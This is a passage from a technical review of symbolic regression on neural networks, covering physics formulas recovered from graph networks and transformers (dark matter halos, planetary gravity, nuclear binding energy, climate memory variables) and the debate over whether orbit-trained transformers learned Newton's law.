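None of these tests is conclusive. Eighteenth-century astronomers had a short formula for the planets' distances from the Sun, 0.4 + 0.3 × 2ⁿ, in units of the Earth's distance. It fitted most of the known planets and predicted the distances of Uranus and the asteroid Ceres to within about 2% before astronomers discovered them. But it put Neptune 29% too far out. Nobody had a theory explaining why the formula should hold.

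### The density around dark matter halos

About 85% of the matter in the universe is dark matter, which gathers in clumps called halos. Cranmer and colleagues looked for a formula that predicts a halo's overdensity δ from its own properties and those of its neighbours. Overdensity is the density at the halo relative to the average density, so δ = 0 means average and δ = 1 means twice the average.

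The data came from a simulation with 215,854 halos. The simulation follows the known law of gravity but has no built-in formula for overdensity. Cranmer and colleagues linked halos less than 50 distance units apart (a unit is about 3 million light years) and trained a graph network with the L1 penalty on its messages. After training, only one of the 100 message components varied noticeably. The network had therefore reduced each neighbour's influence to a single number, although the researchers had not required this.

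They fitted one formula to this component and another to the node function, then combined them:

$$\hat\delta_i = C_1 + \frac{e_i}{C_2 + C_3 M_i}, \qquad e_i = \sum_{j \neq i} \frac{C_4 + M_j}{C_5 + (C_6\, r_{ij})^{C_7}}$$

Here M is a halo's mass, r is the distance between two halos, and C₁ to C₇ are constants. The researchers took the formula's form from the network, then refitted the constants to the simulation data.

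For comparison, they wrote a formula by hand that adds up the masses of all neighbours within 20 units:

$$\hat\delta_i = C_1 + (C_2 + C_3 M_i)\, e_i, \qquad e_i = \sum_{r_{ij} < 20} M_j$$

| Formula | Average error |
|---|---|
| The same value for every halo | 0.421 |
| Hand-designed | 0.121 |
| Extracted, using speeds instead of masses | 0.120 |
| Extracted, using masses | 0.088 |

The third formula came from a separate network that did not receive the masses. Heavier halos pull their neighbours to higher speeds, so relative speed can partly stand in for mass. This formula could be useful because astronomers can observe speeds more directly than masses.

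With its fitted constants, the extracted formula is more like the hand-designed one than it looks. C₇ is 20.3, so a neighbour's weight stays nearly constant up to a certain distance and then drops sharply. If d is the distance at which the weight is half its maximum, the weight is 99% of the maximum at 0.8d and 2% at 1.2d. This is almost the sharp cutoff of the hand-designed formula, but the researchers fitted the radius instead of setting it at 20. Fitting the radius may by itself explain some of the improvement, and they did not report a version of the hand-designed formula with a fitted radius.

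Given the same neighbours, the hand-designed formula predicts a higher overdensity for a heavier halo, whereas the extracted formula predicts a lower one. Cranmer and colleagues say that the extracted formula captures a well-known relationship between a halo's mass and its surroundings, but they describe some of the differences between the formulas as less clear and leave them to a later study.

The out-of-distribution test is stronger evidence. The researchers removed the densest fifth of the halos, all with δ above 1, and repeated the whole procedure on the rest. They obtained a formula of the same form, and it made better predictions for the removed halos than the network did. Its constants hardly changed, with C₂ going from 3.80 to 3.77 and C₇ from 20.3 to 21.3. This form is therefore unlikely to be an accident of the sample, although all the halos came from one simulation and the researchers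 did not test the formula on observations of the sky.

### Gravity from the orbits of planets and moons

Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022) applied a similar method to the solar system in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*. They took the positions and velocities of 31 bodies (the Sun, the planets and the larger moons) from NASA's HORIZONS service, at half-hour intervals from 1980 to 2013. They trained a graph network on the first 30 years and validated it on the last three.

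Lemos and colleagues used the positions of 31 bodies at half-hour intervals over 33 years. They describe these trajectories as observed, but HORIZONS calculated them from a model of gravity that astronomers had fitted to observations. The data therefore describe real bodies but already depend on the law that the researchers wanted to recover.

The network did not receive the masses, so each body had a trainable number in place of its mass, except the Sun, whose value the researchers fixed at 1. For each pair of bodies, the network computed a force from their displacement and their two masses. The architecture then applied Newton's third law, which made the forces on the two bodies equal and opposite, and his second law, which gave each body's acceleration as its total force divided by its mass. The particle networks described earlier could learn linear mixtures of the force components because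 their node function could undo the mixing, but this network had no node function that could do so.

These laws make it possible to learn the masses. If the Earth's pull accelerates the Moon 81 times as much as the Moon's pull accelerates the Earth, then the Earth has 81 times the Moon's mass, because the two forces are equal and opposite.

After training, the average squared relative error in the accelerations was about 0.2%, which corresponds to a typical error of roughly 4.5%. The learned masses were off by 9.1% on average. The predicted orbits stayed close to the true ones for a few months and then drifted away.

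PySR then fitted a formula to 500 examples of the force function, using the four arithmetic operations and the distance r as an extra variable. Of more than 100 million candidates, the one with the highest score was Newton's law of gravitation:

$$\vec{F} = -\frac{G M_1 M_2}{r^3}\,\vec{r}$$

The vector r divided by r³ has length 1/r², so the formula is the usual inverse-square law. The fitted value of G was close to the true one. Lemos and colleagues replaced the network's force function with the formula and refitted the masses, which reduced the average error in the masses to 1.6%. With these masses, the formula predicted the orbits as accurately as Newton's law did with the true masses.

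The remaining errors were largest for bodies that hardly affect the others. A body's own mass cancels out of its acceleration under gravity, so its mass can be inferred only from its pull on other bodies. Mercury and Venus have no moons, so their masses were hard to estimate. The data were enough to recover the law but contained very little information about some of the hidden quantities, which is a problem of identifiability.

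The network's accuracy also limits what this method can find. The force function has errors of several percent, while general relativity changes even Mercury's acceleration by less than a millionth. The method therefore could not have found this correction, although it recovered the main law.

Lemos and colleagues say they could recover the law only because they used inductive biases, particularly Newton's second and third laws and spherical symmetry. They also used spherical coordinates and logarithms of distances, and randomly rotated the data during training. The search still had to find how the force depends on distance and on the two masses. General-purpose transformers trained on simulated orbits have no such laws built in, and researchers disagree about what these models learn.

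### The binding energy of atomic nuclei

*From Neurons to Neutrons* (Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues, 2024) fitted formulas to the activations of a network with much less physics built in. The network predicted properties of 3,363 nuclei, including binding energy, the energy needed to separate a nucleus into its protons and neutrons.

Physicists have an approximate formula for binding energy, the semi-empirical mass formula. For Z protons, N neutrons and a total of A = Z + N, it is

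$$E = a_V A - a_S A^{2/3} - a_C \frac{Z^2 - Z}{A^{1/3}} - a_A \frac{(N-Z)^2}{A} + \text{pairing}$$

The formula treats the nucleus as a drop of liquid. The first term is proportional to its volume, and the second corrects for particles at the surface, which have fewer neighbours. The third describes the electrical repulsion between protons. The fourth penalizes unequal numbers of protons and neutrons, and the last depends on whether each number is odd or even.

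The network was a small transformer with fixed, equal attention, like the one that used the pizza algorithm for modular addition. Each value of Z and N was a separate token, so nothing in the input showed that 50 comes after 49. Networks that predicted new nuclei well tended to put the numbers in order, often along a helix. The helix appeared only when the network was trained to predict binding energy. It also depended on weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small. Without weight decay, a network with somewhat comparable accuracy arranged the numbers along a continuous curve instead of a helix.

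For symbolic regression, Kitouni and colleagues used the last hidden layer. Its activations need only a weighted sum to become the output, so formulas for the activations can be added up to give a formula for the energy. To choose coordinates, the researchers used principal components, which are the combinations of units that vary most across the data. PySR expressed these components in terms of Z and N. A linear regression on the measured energies then combined two of the formulas:

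$$E = a_1\big(-0.09 + 10^{-6}Z^2\big)\big[A + 2.5\sin(0.25 - 0.13N + 0.2Z)\big] + a_2\, 0.97^N + b$$

This formula had a typical (root-mean-square) error of about 4,600 keV, compared with 8,000 keV for the semi-empirical formula on the same data. For scale, the binding energy of lead-208 is about 1,636,000 keV.

The comparison is less favourable to the new formula than it looks, partly because the new formula has ten fitted constants and the semi-empirical formula has five. Kitouni and colleagues fitted a₁, a₂ and b to the dataset on which they report the error, and do not say whether they also refitted the older formula's coefficients. They also did not compare the new formula with refined versions of the older one, which have extra terms. The network fitted its training data to within tens of keV, so the new formula leaves out most of the detail the network had learned.

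The formula also fails badly for very light nuclei. With the published constants, it gives helium-4 a binding energy of about −26,000 keV, which would mean the nucleus could release energy by falling apart. The measured value is about +28,300 keV. For lead-208, the formula is within 1% of the measured value.

Kitouni and colleagues acknowledge that their formula is less interpretable than the semi-empirical one. The first part of their formula grows roughly in proportion to A, like the volume term, but nobody has given a physical reason for the sine or for 0.97ᴺ. The researchers learned more about the physics by comparing the network's principal components with known terms than by symbolic regression. One component resembled the volume term and another the pairing term. A third had steps like those that physicists explain by "magic numbers" of protons or neutrons, which make nuclei unusually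 stable. The extracted formula contains neither the pairing term nor the magic numbers.

### Memory variables for climate models

Climate models divide the atmosphere into cells about 100 kilometres wide, which are too large to show individual clouds, so they estimate the clouds' effects from the average conditions in each cell. Most of these estimates use only present conditions, although storms also depend on what happened hours earlier.

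Schönfeld, Beucler and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Prognostic Variables for AI Convective Parameterizations via Symbolic Distillation*, trained an autoencoder to compress past conditions into a few memory variables z. A second network combined these with present conditions x to predict the effect of the unresolved processes. The researchers then froze the encoder, calculated how fast its variables changed, and searched for an equation of the form

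$$\frac{dz}{dt} = f(x, z)$$

With such an equation, a climate model could update z at each step without storing past conditions or running the encoder.

A linear equation was enough to keep most of the benefit. Such an equation can act as a memory. In the invented example dz/dt = x − z/6, with time in hours, z is a running sum of past values of x in which each value's weight falls by about 15% every hour.

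Schönfeld and colleagues tested the equations in the Lorenz-96 system, a simplified model of the atmosphere, and on rainfall from detailed atmospheric simulations. In both cases, predictions were better than those of a model without memory. The daily cycle of rain over tropical land also became more realistic. These were substitution tests in which the equation replaced the encoder but the second network stayed in place. The rainfall test used recorded simulation data and did not feed the predictions back into a running climate model, where errors could build up.

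Success depended strongly on the autoencoder's settings, including the numbers of past steps and memory variables. To choose these settings, the researchers trained another network to predict dz/dt from x and z. This check is useful for anyone fitting formulas to activations, because if a flexible network cannot make the prediction, no formula will, and training a network is much faster than a symbolic search. But the researchers therefore selected an encoder whose variables were easy to predict, so their success does not show that a typical encoder would have a simple equation.

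They also report that PySR gave uncompetitive results in a brief test. They obtained their equations with SINDy and another search program, QLattice. The equations describe how the memory variables change, but somebody still has to work out what each variable represents.

### Formulas from noisy or calculated data

Several formulas may fit the same measurements. Ibata and colleagues applied their program, which trains a network to stand in for the data, to real observations of rotating galaxies. Stars far from the centre of a galaxy accelerate more than the gravity of its visible matter can explain. Astronomers had already found that the actual acceleration follows a regular curve when plotted against the acceleration that visible matter alone would cause.

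The program received the contribution of each kind of visible matter separately and found how to combine them into this one variable. The resulting relation also worked for galaxies left out of the fit. But the data did not determine a unique formula for the curve, which agrees with astronomers' earlier findings. Reporting only the highest-scoring formula would hide this uncertainty.

The galaxy data also show the risk of extrapolating a formula. Lemos and colleagues write that their gravity formula, unlike their network, can model the motion of galaxies. But the formula needs more than the visible matter to do so, which they could not have learned from solar system data.

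In materials science, researchers often fit formulas directly to calculated data. Lazarev and Ustyuzhanin (2025), in *Symbolic regression for defect interactions in 2D materials*, did not extract anything from a trained predictor, although their search program uses a neural network to propose formulas. They studied sheets of material a few atoms thick with two defects, such as missing atoms, and calculated the energy for different distances x between them. For one missing molybdenum atom and one missing sulphur atom, the energy per defect was

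$$E = 4.895 + \big(\cos(0.5)\cos(8 - 2x) - 1\big)\,x^2 e^{-x}$$

Lazarev and Ustyuzhanin report results comparable, and in some cases identical, to those of graph networks. They made the search much easier by assuming that defects interact in pairs and that only the distance between them matters. These assumptions reduce the 576 coordinates of a 192-atom sheet to a single variable.

They argue that the formula is physically meaningful because it oscillates and fades with distance, like known interactions between electrons and defects. However, the interactions they cite fade as a power of the distance, whereas their formula fades exponentially. They also included cosines and exponentials among the operators and required reasonable behaviour at large distances. The agreement with theory is suggestive, but it is much weaker evidence than if the search had found the same form without these restrictions.

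### Whether going through a network helps

Lemos and colleagues argue for training a network first because training can adjust thousands of weights and 30 unknown masses together by following gradients. A symbolic search would have to refit all the masses for each formula it tried. They expect that searching the data directly would take orders of magnitude longer, but they do not report trying it.

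Kitouni and colleagues also fitted formulas directly to the binding energies. With the same number of free parameters, these formulas made considerably worse predictions than the one from the network's activations. The researchers give no error figures for the direct fits, so readers cannot judge how large the gap was or how thorough the search was. They also note that the result could depend on the data, the network and the search program.

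Cranmer and colleagues report no direct search for the halo formula, so it is unclear, as with their force laws, how well one would do if the researchers also built in the sum over neighbours.

The network was most clearly needed in the climate study, because the memory variables did not exist until the autoencoder created them. In the solar system study, the network's main advantage was probably that it could estimate hidden masses before anyone knew the force law. Only the nuclear study directly supports the stronger claim that a network's features can be easier to describe with formulas than the original data, and its evidence comes from one dataset and a comparison with an unreported baseline.

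### How selection affects the results

Researchers make many choices between training a network and publishing a formula. *Neural Network-Guided Symbolic Regression for Interpretable Descriptor Discovery in Perovskite Catalysts* (2025) documents its search in detail. A network only helped to choose the input variables, and the researchers then fitted formulas to the data. They ran the search with 432 combinations of settings and obtained 432 formulas. They selected the best formula at each length, 12 in all, for further analysis and judged four of them physically rational.

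The check did not provide independent confirmation, because "physically rational" meant that the formula showed the same upward or downward trends as the original dataset. If each of 432 independent searches produced a worthless formula with a 1% chance of passing the check by luck, the chance that at least one would pass would be about 99%. The real searches used the same data and were not independent, so this figure is only a rough guide.

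Some selection is harmless. Lemos and colleagues restarted training whenever the validation loss stayed above 0.5, because the network had probably become stuck. This rule does not use the true law, so it does not favour Newton's formula over another that predicts equally well. Their choice of coordinates and operators is harder to assess, because they knew which formula they hoped to find. Lazarev and Ustyuzhanin sometimes chose a simpler formula over the most accurate one. That may be sensible, but another researcher could reasonably choose differently.

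Readers also rarely learn how many other datasets or networks the researchers tried. Cranmer and colleagues listed failures as well as successes in their comparison of simulated forces, but the studies of scientific data each describe only one or two systems, so nobody can calculate a success rate from them. Researchers could make a new formula more convincing by fixing the operators and the selection rule in advance, and by keeping some data for a single test at the end.

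## The dispute over transformers trained on planetary orbits

The graph network that recovered the law of gravitation from solar system data had two of Newton's laws of motion built into its architecture. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on simulated orbits without building in any physics. It predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly. But when they trained it further to predict forces, symbolic regression on its output never returned Newton's law of gravitation.

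Two replies appeared in February 2026. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn et al., 2026) attributes the failure to the form of the transformer's input data. *The Observer Effect in World Models* (Internò, Yamaguchi et al., 2026) argues that the transformer had encoded the force and that the further training damaged the encoding.

### The transformer and its training data

Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one to ten planets, and recorded the positions of all the bodies every week or every six months. Each coordinate could range from −50 to 50 astronomical units (1 AU is the Earth's average distance from the Sun). They divided this range into 7,000 bins, each about 0.014 AU wide, and gave every bin its own token. They then trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 20 billion tokens to predict the next position from the earlier ones.

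The transformer's predictions for new solar systems had an R² above 0.9999. Its mean squared error a hundred steps ahead was 0.00004, compared with 0.04 for predicting that every planet stays in place.

### The inductive bias probe

To find out what these predictions were based on, Vafa and colleagues tested how the transformer adapted to new tasks. In Newtonian mechanics, the state of a solar system consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of its bodies. If the transformer keeps track of this state, it should quickly learn to predict other quantities that depend on the state.

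The inductive bias probe uses many small datasets in which the output is some function of the state. The researchers fine-tune a fresh copy of the model on each dataset, meaning that they continue training it and let its weights change. They then compare the copies' predictions for new inputs. Two inputs with the same state should get the same prediction from any one copy, while inputs with different states should usually get different predictions. For tasks with yes-or-no answers and a limited number of states, this gives two scores:

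$$\text{R-IB} = P\big(m_D(x_i) = m_D(x_j)\ \big|\ \phi(x_i) = \phi(x_j)\big)$$

$$\text{D-IB} = 1 - P\big(m_D(x_i) = m_D(x_j)\ \big|\ \phi(x_i) \neq \phi(x_j)\big)$$

Here φ(x) is the state for input x, and m_D is the copy of the model fine-tuned on dataset D. A model that always gives the same answer scores 1 on R-IB but 0 on D-IB, so a good model needs high scores on both.

The state of an orbit varies continuously, so the probe measures how far apart two predictions are, averaged over the datasets:

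$$I(x_i, x_j) = -\,\mathbb{E}_D\big[(m_D(x_i) - m_D(x_j))^2\big]$$

It compares this value with the one for an "oracle", a simple model that receives the true state. Suppose the oracle's predictions for two states differ by 0.1 on each of three datasets. The oracle's value is −0.01, so the two states are nearly equivalent. If the transformer's predictions for the same states differ by 1, 1 and 2, its value is −2, and it treats similar states as different.

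Vafa and colleagues used 100 datasets of 100 examples, in which each output was a weighted sum of six state variables. The transformer's values had little relation to the oracle's.

The probe depends only on which inputs share a state, so it does not require choosing coordinates for the activations. But someone has to specify the state in advance, a limitation Vafa and colleagues acknowledge.

### Five formulas for one force

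They then fine-tuned the transformer to predict the gravitational force. In a test on the real solar system, they supplied the correct force at 1% of the points on each planet's orbit, and the transformer predicted the rest poorly.

For symbolic regression, they used a larger set of simulated systems, each with one planet. They fine-tuned the transformer on 9,000 of these, plus two labelled points from each of 1,000 test systems. PySR then fitted a formula to the predicted strength of the force at 1,000 test points, using the planet's mass m₁, the star's mass m₂ and the distance r. They repeated this for five random samples of test points:

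| Sample | Formula, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| 1 | [sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |

The correct formula is m₁m₂/r². PySR recovered it in all five samples from the predictions of an oracle that averaged the known forces at the two most similar training states.

Vafa and colleagues fitted the formulas to the outputs of the fine-tuned model, not to any activations, so the formulas do not describe what the original transformer computed internally.

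They conclude that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. However, all five samples came from one fine-tuned model and one test set. That model computes a single function, so the formulas differ because of the sampling and the search. Three of them do not contain the distance. The second formula is practically a constant, staying within about 0.000002 of 0.5403, because the simulated planets have at most a thousandth of the Sun's mass. In the third, 0.48/m₁ is at least 480, so tiny changes in mass make the sine swing between −1 and 1. A search can easily return formulas like these when no short formula fits well. They are good evidence that the predictions did not follow Newton's law, but not that the model had learned five other laws.

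The task also had an identifiability problem. The force on a planet is proportional to its mass, but its orbit contains almost no information about that mass, because the simulated planets do not pull on one another and the star hardly moves. The oracle received the mass directly, while the transformer could infer it only from the two labelled points for each test system. A model that computed gravitational acceleration perfectly could therefore still have failed the task.

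Two of their other tests are less vulnerable to this objection. In the solar system test, they rescaled the forces so that the largest force on each planet was 1, which removes the mass. In the other, they trained a new transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, orbiting their common centre of mass. The relative sizes of the two orbits then give the ratio of the masses. PySR returned m₁/exp(r), which is still wrong, although it increases with one of the masses and decreases with distance.

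A network may learn only as much about the state as its predictions require. Vafa and colleagues also trained networks on transcripts of the board game Othello, and the moves these networks predicted were almost always legal. When the researchers fine-tuned one network to reconstruct the board, the reconstructed board often had pieces in the wrong places, but it frequently had the same legal moves as the real board.

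In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, the study's lead author limits the claim to what models have done so far, not what they could do.

### What the bins do to space

Liu and colleagues begin with the tokens. Each bin's embedding is a list of 768 numbers that start out random, so the embeddings of two neighbouring bins are initially no more alike than those of two bins at opposite ends of the range. The transformer has to learn from the data which bins are close together.

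Liu and colleagues tested how well the released model had learned the coordinate of each bin by training linear probes on its embeddings. A linear probe is a linear map that predicts a chosen quantity from the internal values of a frozen network. The R² was about 0.86 for both x and y. Over a range of 100 AU, this corresponds to a typical error of about 11 AU, which is more than Saturn's distance from the Sun. A circular orbit became four fuzzy clouds of points when reconstructed from the probes' predictions.

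They studied the problem further in small transformers trained on sine waves. With V bins and D training tokens, the quality of the map followed

$$1 - R^2 \approx 0.52\, D^{-1.15}\, V^{1.33}$$

so doubling the number of bins required about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map. This formula does not extend to the large transformer. With 7,000 bins and 20 billion tokens it would give an almost perfect map, and Liu and colleagues themselves found that the benefit of more data shrank at larger scales.

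Liu and colleagues say the poor map prevents the model from learning gravity, because the force depends on distance. The conference abstract of *From Kepler to Newton* describes spatial smoothness as a requirement for learning any world model. But the large transformer predicted positions accurately, so it must have represented them precisely in some form. The embeddings may encode the positions nonlinearly, or later layers may reconstruct them. Liu and colleagues mention nonlinear storage as a possibility but did not test for it on that model.

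Liu and colleagues' solution is to give the transformer coordinates as ordinary numbers. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found that tokens worked better. Liu and colleagues explain that this was because small errors build up when the transformer uses its own predictions as inputs, and can send the predicted planet into the sun or off to infinity. They reduced the problem by adding random noise to the earlier positions during training, so that the transformer learned to correct small errors. With a suitable amount of noise, ordinary numbers gave better predictions than tokens at every dataset size they tested.

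### Continuing an ellipse or calculating a force

Continuous coordinates did not by themselves produce a network that relied on forces. The number of earlier positions that the transformer could see, known as its context length, made the difference. Liu and colleagues trained linear probes for the force and for the shape of the orbit. These are the best R² values across the layers:

| Context length | Strength and components of the force | Axes and orientation of the ellipse |
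|---|---|---|
| 2 positions | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 positions | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

They call the network with a long context Keplerian, because it seems to fit an ellipse to the earlier positions and continue it. They call the one with a short context Newtonian, because it seems to calculate the force and take one step forward. If a is the acceleration, the Newtonian step is approximately

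$$\mathbf{r}_{t+1} \approx 2\mathbf{r}_t - \mathbf{r}_{t-1} + \mathbf{a}\,(\Delta t)^2, \qquad \mathbf{a} = -\frac{GM\,\mathbf{r}_t}{|\mathbf{r}_t|^3}$$

The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, and the last adds the effect of gravity.

This equation also shows why the probe's R² of 0.999 is weaker evidence than it seems. Rearranging it gives the acceleration as a weighted sum of the two input positions and the predicted position. If the network keeps the inputs and predicts the next position accurately, a linear probe can calculate the approximate force from these three positions, however the network made its prediction. The approximation is poor when a planet passes close to the star, so this probably does not explain the whole result.

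Two positions are enough only because Liu and colleagues gave every star the same mass. In the original data, the star's mass ranged from 0.5 to 5 times the Sun's. Two positions determine where a planet is and how fast it is moving, but at least one more is needed to determine how strongly a star of unknown mass pulls on it.

The original tokens were also too coarse for calculations over a few weeks. In one week, the Sun's gravity bends the Earth's path away from a straight line by about 0.0145 AU by this measure, roughly the width of one bin. For Jupiter, the effect is about a twenty-seventh of a bin. A network given only the last few weekly positions could hardly detect the Sun's pull on Jupiter, so it would need a long history.

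Learning ellipses was a reasonable solution to the original task. Vafa and colleagues generated each orbit by solving Kepler's equation, which gives a planet's position on a known ellipse at a given time. A network that continues an ellipse therefore does much the same thing as the program that produced its training data. Liu and colleagues report that longer contexts gave more accurate predictions, so training for accuracy alone would favour the Keplerian network. They speculate that a Newtonian network would do better in unfamiliar situations, but do not test this.

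They describe their assumptions as minimal, and they built in much less physics than the designers of the graph network. But they chose a context of two because they knew that Newton's equation of motion is second-order, meaning that position and velocity determine what happens next. Someone investigating an unknown law would have to try several context lengths and would not know which quantities to probe for. Liu and colleagues did not extract a formula themselves, but they acknowledge this second problem and suggest adding symbolic regression to search the activations automatically.

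### Probing without fine-tuning

Internò and colleagues kept the original kind of training and changed the test. Their method, PhyIP, freezes the transformer and trains only a linear probe on its activations h:

$$\hat{s}_{t+1} = W h_t + b$$

Here s is the quantity of interest, such as the force, and W and b are the probe's weights. The same probe has to work at every time step. Symbolic regression then looks for a formula that gives the probe's outputs in terms of masses and distances.

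They trained a transformer of the same size on orbits and compared several ways of reading the force from it. The table gives the average percentage error and the correlation with the true force on new systems outside the training range:

| Method | Error | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on frozen activations | 24.5% | 0.91 |
| Small nonlinear network on frozen activations | 22.5% | 0.88 |
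| Linear probe on raw coordinates | 65.2% | 0.45 |
| Fine-tuning the last layer | 45.3% | 0.65 |
| Fine-tuning the whole transformer | 81.5% | 0.05 |

On the real solar system, the frozen probe worked for most planets, but its correlation was only about 0.4 for Venus and its error was about 70% for Uranus. The fine-tuned transformer did worse, with a correlation of about −0.9 for Jupiter.

Internò and colleagues traced the damage mainly to blocks 5 to 10 of the transformer, where fine-tuning changed the weights by about 10%. Among the units whose weights changed most, the strongest correlation with speed or distance fell by about 0.15, while the correlation with mass stayed the same. They conclude that the fine-tuned transformer could no longer express an inverse-square law. Their evidence doesn't support this conclusion, because a fall of 0.15 doesn't show that the information about speed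 or distance was erased, and the transformer still receives the positions, from which it could calculate the distance.

The comparison may also be unfair to fine-tuning. Internò and colleagues list a learning rate of 0.001 for it, five times the rate that Vafa and colleagues found best for predicting force vectors. The training data also seem to differ, since the probe had 10,000 training trajectories, while every star in the fine-tuning data had the same mass. Internò and colleagues blame this narrow dataset for part of the damage. The dataset could explain the poor solar system results, but not the five formulas, which came from a model fine-tuned on thousands of systems with different stars.

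They also chose which block to probe by comparing results on the test systems, so the correlation of 0.91 is probably somewhat too high. Their baselines for the orbits do not include a transformer with random weights, so we cannot tell how much of the result comes from what the transformer learned and how much from giving a linear probe hundreds of nonlinear functions of the positions. Even so, the gap between 0.91 and 0.05 is large enough to show that a failure after fine-tuning is poor evidence that the original activations lacked the information.

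### How much of Newton's law came back

The correlation of 0.91 describes the probe, not the formula. The best formula that PySR found for the probe's outputs was

$$F \approx \frac{0.1}{r^2} + \sin(\ldots)$$

Internò and colleagues call the first term the recovered law and call the sine term residual noise. They do not print the expression inside the sine, so readers cannot judge which term matters more. Beyond 1 AU, the first term is less than 0.1, whereas a sine can be as large as 1. The first term also lacks the product of the masses. One of their simpler formulas, 1/(1/r + 1.16), gives a force that grows with distance.

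For comparison, they give the first of the five published formulas from the fine-tuned model. The new formula is closer to Newton's law because it contains 1/r², but it does not meet the standard of exact recovery. It also comes from a probe trained on the correct forces. If the activations contain enough information, a successful probe approximately reproduces those forces, and symbolic regression then rediscovers the formula that generated them. The experiment can show that the force is easy to read from the activations, but the researchers had to know about force already to look for it.

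### Energy in simulated fluids

Internò and colleagues also applied PhyIP to networks trained to predict three kinds of simulated fluid. Here the target was total internal energy, and PySR could use only the four arithmetic operations:

| Simulation | Network's prediction error | Probe's correlation | Formula for the energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turbulent gas in two dimensions | 0.20 | 0.83 | 1.48P |
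| Outer layers of a red supergiant | 0.02 | 0.91 | 1.45P + 0.42ρv² |
| Supernova | 0.30 to 0.40 | about 0.2 at most | 0.35 − 0.06/(P + 0.2) |

P is pressure, ρ is density and v is the speed of the gas towards or away from the star's centre. For the first two simulations, the table shows the network that predicted best.

In the turbulent gas, the true energy is 1.5P, so the first formula is almost exact. But pressure was one of the network's inputs, so a linear probe could find this formula even if the network only passed the pressure on. A linear probe on the raw inputs had a correlation of just 0.32, but this doesn't establish that the network had learned something more, because the two probes had different constraints. The raw-input probe had a separate coefficient for every variable at every point of a 128 × 128 grid, about 65,000 in all, while the probe on the activations used the same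 coefficients at every point. With that same restriction, a raw-input probe could have multiplied the pressure by 1.5 and summed the results.

For the red supergiant, Internò and colleagues interpret 0.42ρv² as a correction for kinetic energy and point out that it has the right units. But they had set PySR to heavily penalise formulas with inconsistent units, so the units don't independently confirm their interpretation. Internal energy also excludes the kinetic energy of the moving gas, so the term's physical meaning is unclear.

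The supernova case is more informative. The networks predicted it badly, the probes found almost nothing, and PySR returned a formula without physical meaning. But fine-tuning a whole network raised the correlation to 0.71 and cut the error from 140% to 18%. The network must have learned most of this from the new labels. Fine-tuning can therefore make it look as if a network had already learned something it had not, as well as hide something it had learned.

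### Encoded information and used information

Even if a probe reads the force perfectly, the network may not use it to predict the next position. No reply from Vafa and colleagues to either critique has come to light, but Liao and Cao (2026), in *The Objective Decides*, address this gap directly. They train a probe for a quantity φ, such as energy, and treat its weights as a direction u in the space of activations. They then take the activations for one state, s, and replace only the part along u with the value from another state, s′:

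$$h' = h(s) + u\,\big(u\cdot h(s') - u\cdot h(s)\big)$$

They run the rest of the network and measure τ, the correlation between the change in its output and the difference in φ between the two states. If τ is near zero, the output does not follow the new value.

In a network trained to predict the motion of a pendulum, the probe recovered energy with an R² of 1.00, but τ was −0.01, so the network encoded energy without using it along the probe's direction. The result was similar for a planet under an inverse-square force, where R² for energy was 0.80 and τ was −0.02. In Poseidon-B, a pretrained fluid model with 158 million parameters, R² for kinetic energy was 0.92 and τ was 0.06.

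Liao and Cao then trained a new output to predict a quantity related to energy from the same frozen activations. For the pendulum, τ rose to 0.97. They take this as evidence that the training objective determines whether a network uses a quantity. But an output trained to predict energy should respond to changes in the encoded energy, so this half of the experiment provides little evidence about the original network.

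A more useful result comes from 12 networks trained on a task with a misleading shortcut. Outside the training conditions, six networks were always right and the other six were right only 14% of the time. The difference between the two τ values distinguished the groups, but probe accuracy did not, because probes recovered the relevant quantity perfectly from all 12 networks.

These experiments do not show that the orbit transformers predict without using force. A network can predict a pendulum's next state from its position and speed without computing its energy, but a Newtonian network does need the force. Changing a single direction can also miss information that the network stores in several places, as Liao and Cao acknowledge. Some of their numbers also need checking, because they report one τ of −1.02 and a correlation cannot be below −1.

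Applying the same intervention to an orbit transformer would give more direct evidence than another probe. If the network uses the encoded force, changing the encoded acceleration by Δa should move the predicted position by about Δa(Δt)². A Keplerian network might encode the force just as clearly but not respond this way. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Internò and colleagues report such a test.

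## Formulas fitted inside language models

The orbit transformers had a single task and took positions as input, so it was clear which variables a formula should contain. This is much less clear for a general-purpose language model, which has many tasks and takes text as input. Arithmetic questions are the easiest place to start, because their inputs are numbers and the right formula is obvious.

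### Formulas for a model's answers

Tan and colleagues asked Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, to add or multiply two three-digit numbers, convert temperatures from Celsius to Fahrenheit, and count the 1s in a string of six binary digits. A program inserted the numbers into a fixed question, extracted the final number from the model's reply and passed it to PySR. The resulting formulas describe the model's answers, not its activations. They would also reflect any mistakes the program made in reading the replies.

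For every task except counting, PySR found the correct equation but gave a longer one a higher score. For multiplication, the selected formula was

$$x_1\left(x_0 + \frac{1}{1.66 - 31.3\sin(x_0)}\right)$$

The fraction makes little difference to ordinary multiplication except at four values of the first number. For 484 × 726, it changes the answer from 351,384 to about 351,219, or by 0.05%. But when the first number is 132, 223, 842 or 933, the denominator is almost zero and, with the constants as printed, the fraction changes the answer by at least 290 times the second number. PySR may have added the fraction to fit a few very wrong answers, since one product that is off by hundreds of thousands can outweigh all the small errors. The temperature formula similarly contains 1/(x − 51.87), 1/(x − 129.65) and 1/(x − 168.86), each of which grows large only near one temperature.

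The mistakes are probably real, because the researchers always took the model's most likely next token, so the same question always gets the same answer. Tan and colleagues interpret the extra terms as a systematic bias, but such a bias should also appear in questions that PySR did not see. A second sample of questions would show whether the same corrections return. Until somebody checks this, overfitting to individual mistakes explains the terms at least as well.

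The search was also unlikely to find a more natural description of the errors. PySR could take the sine only of a single variable or constant, so every wave in x₀ had a period of 2π, or about 6.28. Errors in decimal arithmetic would more plausibly repeat every 10 or 100.

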